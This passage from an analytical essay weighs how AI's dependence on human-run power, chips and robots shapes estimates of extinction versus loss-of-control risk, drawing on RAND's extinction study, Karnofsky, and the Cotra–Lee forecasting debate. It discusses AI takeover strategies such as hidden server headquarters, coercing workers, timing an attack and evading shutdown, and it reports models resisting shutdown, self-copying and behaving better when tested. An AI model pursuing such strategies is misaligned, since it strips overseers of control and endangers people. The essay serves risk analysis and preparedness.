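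For molecular machines, the next laboratory steps would be to build tools that researchers can reload and to have a second group repeat CBN's results. The step after that would be to build a solid object of thousands of atoms automatically, using many tools at once and finding and fixing errors along the way. For engineered organisms, it would be a good sign if one made a useful part on instruction and its descendants could still do so after hundreds of generations. Automated laboratories would need to run for months without people preparing materials or repairing equipment.

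None of these would remove the need for mines and chip factories. Replacing them would take a machine that can copy itself from simple chemicals, make other things when instructed, and either run AI or build computers that do.

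## What physical dependence does to estimates of loss-of-control risk

An AI that killed everyone today would soon lose its electricity, so AI is less likely to cause human extinction while it still needs human workers. That need protects people much less against an AI that seizes control and keeps them working. Someone who expects AI to need people for decades should therefore lower their estimate of extinction risk a lot, but their estimate of loss-of-control risk much less.

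### Three outcomes

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review published in February, defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. At least three very different outcomes fit that definition.

| Outcome | Example | Must the AI be self-sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| AI is out of control but depends on people | Copies of a model run on hacked servers, and nobody can remove them all | No |
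| AI controls people who keep working | Staff run power stations and chip factories on an AI's orders | No |
| Human extinction | An AI releases several engineered diseases | Only if it means to outlast humanity |

As long as an AI depends on people, people can cut off what it needs. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) calls these needs "survival dependencies" and lists five: data centres, networks, power, factories and robots. The responses it proposes range from isolating particular systems to shutting down power and industry, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent human extinction.

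People need the grid too. Hospitals and water pumps run on the same electricity as data centres, so a government might hesitate to cut the power, giving the AI time to spread. Turning the power back on could also revive the AI if copies had stayed dormant on scattered devices. Gruetzemacher recommends preparing in advance, with more secure supplies of food and medicine, backup power, and emergency switches that only people can operate. Leaders would then be more willing to order a shutdown, and an AI considering a takeover would have more reason to expect failure.

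An AI might avoid a shutdown by controlling the people who could order one. Planned Obsolescence says it is plausible that AI systems could take over the world and stay firmly in control while people still did key physical jobs. Similarly, a dictator doesn't need to be able to run a power station alone if its staff keep working.

People can also lose control without any AI gaining it, as Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They define control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. If thousands of AI systems managed food deliveries and began to disrupt each other's plans, people could no longer count on getting food. This kind of failure can happen without robots and without any AI being in charge.

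Even a successful AI takeover wouldn't necessarily kill everyone. According to Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, an AI might kill many people to seize or keep power, and the later growth of its industry might kill people as a side effect. An AI that still needed human workers could kill its opponents and spare the workers. But the growth of its industry could hardly kill everyone, because the industry couldn't run without workers.

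### Would killing everyone be suicide?

AI Impacts argues that an AI that killed everyone would probably also kill itself. The argument is a response to Yudkowsky's warning that losing a conflict with a powerful AI could be as deadly as everybody on Earth falling over dead within the same second. If that happened now, nobody would run the power stations or make new chips. An AI with long-term goals has to survive to pursue them, so before killing everyone, it would need to know that it could do this work itself.

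AI Impacts says the AI would have to practise to be sure it could maintain its own infrastructure. People might not notice an AI lying about its goals, but they would be much more likely to notice it making chips or running its own grid. The AI could instead persuade or coerce everyone with the necessary skills, but those people work for many companies in many countries, so this would be harder than winning over a small group of its choice.

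The argument is sound for today's AI, since most of the grid would probably fail within a day without people. It is weaker for future AI, partly because an AI could learn some of the work after people had gone. The AI would need power and capable robots from the start, but its existing chips might last for years or decades. An AI that could learn to make chips in that time would meet Cotra's definition of self-sufficiency before it had built any chip factories, so people watching for an AI practising chipmaking would not detect it.

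The AI might also gamble on attacking before its robots are ready. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it thinks it has a 30% chance of surviving if it kills everyone now. If it waits until its robots are ready, it expects to survive unless people shut it down first, which it thinks is 60% likely. Waiting gives it a 40% chance, so it waits. If it thinks a shutdown is 80% likely, waiting gives it only a 20% chance, and attacking now looks better. So dependence on people restrains an AI least when it expects them to shut it down soon anyway.

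Some AIs may not care whether they survive, so depending on people might not stop them from killing everyone. AI Impacts answers that an AI without long-term goals would also have less reason to kill everyone, but accepts that murder-suicide happens among humans. An AI might also be following the orders of someone who wants everyone dead and might not mind if the AI stopped working afterwards. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists people turning very powerful AI into a weapon as one of two broad paths to catastrophe that worry experts.

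The most serious problem for the argument is that people may build the automated industry themselves because it would be profitable. A chipmaker that ran a factory for a year without staff would announce it as a success. AI would get the practice that AI Impacts expects to expose it, without alarming anyone. The robots might also be in place already. RAND, an American think tank, warns in a paper on robotics that millions of robots may be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries".

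This would be much harder for an AI acting alone, because people would probably notice the industry it was building. According to *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, a hostile AI would probably need a robot economy comparable in size to the world economy, though a much smaller one might be enough.

Commercial automation would probably leave some jobs to people, and an AI that wanted to outlast people would have to automate those jobs. People might notice if it spent money on robots for jobs that human workers already did cheaply, though it could describe the work as ordinary research.

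### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

In 2025 a three-person team at RAND tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they asked whether AI could cause human extinction, not whether it would try. A scenario counted only if everyone died, so the collapse of civilisation was not enough.

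| Method | What the team found | Main obstacle for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Even all of the more than 12,000 warheads would probably leave survivors | People are too numerous and too spread out |
| Engineered diseases | A combination could probably kill nearly everyone | Some communities would isolate themselves |
| Powerful greenhouse gases | A few hundred million tonnes could make the whole Earth uninhabitable | It would have to hide the production from people |

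A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer says a few thousand could eventually revive the species. An AI would therefore have to find and kill the survivors. A less deadly disease might also be enough if nuclear strikes then hit the places where people had survived.

The team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the goal of causing it
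- control of key physical systems, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people into helping, and to avoid detection
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it

Vermeer says the attempt would fail if any of these were missing. In the study's disease scenario, the infrastructure AI now depends on "would almost certainly shut down" once enough people had died, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). The shutdown would protect the remaining people even from an AI that didn't care about its own survival, because the AI would stop working before it had killed everyone.

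Greenhouse gases may be an exception. They stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years, so they would keep heating the Earth after the AI had stopped. The Sociable's three minimum requirements for this scenario don't include surviving without human maintainers. People would run the chemical plants without knowing what the gases were for. But the plan would take a few hundred million tonnes of gas, not much less than the weight of plastic the world makes each year, and it would depend on keeping an operation of that size secret.

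RAND's team couldn't rule out extinction by disease and considered the gases a real extinction threat, though it was unclear how AI would cause it. The team found extinction implausible in all three scenarios unless someone deliberately sought it. Vermeer opposes halting AI development because people would lose its benefits. He recommends cutting nuclear arsenals, restricting the gases, watching for new diseases and funding AI safety research.

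The Existential Risk Observatory criticised the study in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, arguing that a superintelligence wouldn't have to limit itself to the three methods RAND thought of. It also argued that conquerors rarely kill everyone. The Netherlands surrendered after Germany bombed Rotterdam in 1940, killing about 1,150 people, or roughly one in 8,000 of the country's inhabitants. An AI that had gained control in the same way could then take as long as it liked to kill everyone, if it wanted to.

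The ratio leaves out the people who died in several days of fighting before the bombing, and Germany had an army ready to occupy the country. But the example shows how an AI could control a population that kept working. One commenter defended RAND for choosing a narrower question, and added that taking control wouldn't make nuclear weapons deadlier. The Observatory replied that whoever controls a population can order some people to make weapons and use them on the rest. RAND's findings are a reason to lower estimates of sudden extinction, but they provide little evidence about the chance that AI takes control.

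### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AIs of roughly human ability, not only superintelligent ones, could take control because there would be so many of them. Because training a model takes far more computing than running one copy, whoever trained the first human-level AI could, by his calculation, use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year.

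For example, suppose training a model uses $10 billion worth of computing and running one copy of the model for a year uses $40 worth. The computing used for training could then run 250 million copies for a year. These costs are invented, but the result is within Karnofsky's range of 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could also earn money to rent more computers and research how to run more copies on the same chips.

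Karnofsky accepts that switching off the servers, the obvious defence, would make a takeover harder, but he expects the AIs to find at least one safe "headquarters". Human allies could rent property and servers for them in return for money or promises, or under threat. The AIs might also use a company's own data centre while appearing to do their normal work, or make a deal with a government. From there they could build weapons and robots until people hesitated to attack them, as people hesitate to attack many small countries today.

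The number of chips each copy needs would determine how easy a headquarters would be to hide. Suppose each accelerator runs 100 copies and uses 1.5 kilowatts, as in the salvage example. A million copies would need 10,000 accelerators and 15 megawatts, which an ordinary data centre could supply. All 250 million would need 3.75 gigawatts, more than three times the planned capacity of the Abilene campus. A population that large would be easy to find unless its owners thought it was working for them.

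A headquarters would also need spare parts and, in most places, electricity from outside, so people could besiege it. The AIs could still win if enough people kept supplying them or didn't realise there was a conflict. Karnofsky compares this to a civil war, which has some warning signs but can break out very quickly. His argument therefore supports a high estimate of the risk that AIs take control of people who keep working, but it gives much less support to the idea that AIs could outlast them.

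The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also treats loss of control as possible without self-sufficiency. It says AI would need sufficient capabilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a deployment that gave it the opportunity. Its examples of relevant capabilities include deception, persuasion, long-term planning and copying itself to new computers, but not maintaining physical infrastructure such as power stations.

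Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is, and the review doesn't estimate a probability. It found early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at a level that would allow loss of control. At the time, agents consistently failed on longer tasks, and models couldn't reliably complete key steps in copying themselves. Part of that assessment is out of date, because in October stronger models completed the whole copying process in simplified tests.

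In estimates of loss-of-control risk, physical dependence matters most to the opportunities that people give AI. The review recommends looking at how critical a system is, what the AI can reach through it and what the AI is allowed to do. An AI that controlled robots at a power station would have more ways to cause harm than one that only advised the staff, and would also need the staff less.

### Ten years or fifty?

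In January 2026 Cotra wrote that a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. In his debate with her, Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, and he put the chance that it never happens at 10 or 20%.

If the chance were the same every year, Cotra's forecast would be about 7% a year. Lee's would be at most 0.5% a year for the first 20 years, less than a tenth of Cotra's. Cotra and Lee disagree about several separate questions.

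| Question | Cotra | Lee |
|---|---|---|
| What holds humanoid robots back? | Mostly control software | Hands, batteries and durability as well |
| How fast would good robots spread? | A steady production trend would be a good guide | 10 to 20 years from a good prototype to at least 100 million robots |
| Who will do the last few percent of each job? | General-purpose robots | People, probably for a long time |
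| Would AI know how to run a chip factory? | Yes, through training or trial and error | Perhaps not, and relearning it could take decades |
| Could tiny self-copying machines come first? | It is hard to rule out | It might take decades and a new approach |

Cotra and Lee disagree less about how intelligent AI will be. According to Cotra, Lee said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. Most of the gap between their forecasts therefore comes from disagreement about the physical world.

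Lee's pessimism comes partly from reporting on robots. Six years before the debate, he watched delivery robots from the company Starship at George Mason University in Virginia, simple boxes on wheels that carried lunches at four miles an hour. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee isn't sure why, but suspects they needed too much engineering and repair work for a business with low profits.

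He draws a similar lesson from self-driving cars. Ten years ago, he says, Waymo's software handled 99% of situations correctly, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. The cars now work, but Waymo still needs years to build enough of them and get permission to use them.

Starship's experience is weaker evidence about robots that could do most manual work, because such robots would earn far more than food-delivery robots. Waymo's experience is more relevant, because its taxis can call a person for help when they get stuck, while an AI population with no people would have to solve every essential problem by itself.

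Recent production figures suggest that Lee's estimate of 10 to 20 years for good robots to spread may be too long. Going from the 16,000 humanoids made in 2025 to 100 million a year would take between 12 and 13 doublings. If production doubled every year, that would take 12 to 13 years, which is within Lee's range. At the recent pace of one doubling every six months, it would take a little over six years, although a shortage of gears would probably slow growth.

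Even Lee's range doesn't explain his median. If a good prototype appeared in 2036 and took 20 years to spread, there would be enough robots by 2056, about 20 years before his median. The rest of the delay would have to come from a later prototype, missing knowledge, or jobs that companies kept giving to people.

Cotra's date requires progress in many industries at once. Suppose AI production consists of five sectors, and each has an 80% chance of running without people by 2036. If the sectors were independent, the chance that all five would succeed would be 33%. They aren't fully independent, since the same robots could help in all of them, so the chance would be between 33% and 80%, and closer to 80% if general-purpose robots work as well as Cotra expects.

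### Splitting the estimate

The two forecasts lead to very different estimates of extinction risk, but more similar estimates of the risk of losing control. The table below illustrates this with invented risks over the next 20 years. In the early case, self-sufficient AI has a 75% chance of arriving in that time, as Cotra's forecast implies if the yearly chance stays the same. In the late case, the chance is 10%, the top of Lee's range. If self-sufficient AI arrives, the example assumes an 8% chance that it kills everyone within the 20 years.

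| Final outcome | Early case | Late case |
|---|---|---|
| People regain control at very high cost | 6% | 6% |
| AI controls people who keep working | 4% | 4% |
| AI kills everyone although it can't survive alone | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| AI kills everyone once it can survive alone | 6% | 0.8% |
| **Any loss of control** | **16.5%** | **11.3%** |
| **Human extinction** | **6.5%** | **1.3%** |

Moving from the early case to the late case reduces the risk of extinction by four-fifths, but the total risk by less than a third, because only one of the four outcomes changes. Someone who thinks that an AI would most likely keep people working should hardly change their estimate of the total risk.

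The late case may still be too optimistic, because an AI that couldn't yet survive alone might take control of people instead of killing them. If half of the 5.2 percentage points removed from the extinction risk moved to that outcome, its risk would rise from 4% to 6.6%, and the total risk would be 13.9%.

If AI became self-sufficient later, people would also have longer to undo a takeover. Suppose an AI takes control, and people have a 5% chance of regaining it in each year that the AI still needs them. Their overall chance of success is 23% if the AI takes five years to become self-sufficient, and 54% if it takes 15. During that time, people could use strikes, sabotage and power cuts, though the AI would try to prevent them.

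In the late case, some of the risk is only postponed. Lee himself thinks self-sufficient AI is about as likely as not within 50 years. The extra decades would help only if people used them, for example to make AI more trustworthy or to prepare for a shutdown. Cotra warns against waiting for obvious self-sufficiency before introducing safeguards, because AI could take over before then.

### Signs that should change an estimate

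Some signs would suggest that AI systems could become self-sufficient sooner, while others would suggest a higher risk of a takeover in which people keep working. The people best placed to measure these signs often don't study AI risk.

| Sign | What it should change | Who could measure it |
|---|---|---|
| AI production needs thousands of people instead of millions | Raises takeover risk and brings self-sufficiency closer | Researchers with data from chipmakers, mines and power companies |
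| Robots keep each other working for months without human repairs | Brings self-sufficiency closer | Robot makers and their customers |
| A mine, power station or chip line gets through a major repair with nobody on site | Brings self-sufficiency closer | Site owners, with outside inspectors |
| One AI model can control robots from many companies | Raises takeover risk | Regulators and security researchers |
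| AI agents obtain servers, money or workers without permission | Raises takeover risk | AI companies, cloud providers and banks |
| Models resist shutdown or copy themselves more often in tests | Raises the risk that AI escapes control | AI companies and government testers |
| Operators can cut power to data centres quickly without blacking out homes and hospitals | Lowers the risk that a loss of control becomes permanent | Grid operators, through drills |

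*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends studying what AI can do to undermine control and how often it does so. It points to recent tests of self-copying, resistance to shutdown, and AI agents improving the software around them. However, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says models now regularly recognise when they are being tested, so they may behave better in tests than elsewhere.

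A model can hide its intentions in a conversation, but physical signs, such as whether a power station needs a mechanic, are harder to fake. Cotra suggests watching for AI systems that take steps towards supporting themselves, even if they are far from succeeding. An AI that secretly rented a server would be a minor problem in itself. If it also arranged a backup power supply and a stock of spare parts, that would be much stronger evidence that it was preparing to resist a shutdown.

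Two developments in robotics are reasons to expect self-sufficiency somewhat sooner than Lee does. In their debate, Cotra said she would push back her forecast if general-purpose robot control stagnated, but it has improved quickly. Lee said a rapid rise in the number of humanoids would suggest he was wrong, and that rise has begun. There is much less evidence that robots are becoming cheap to repair, another sign Lee named.
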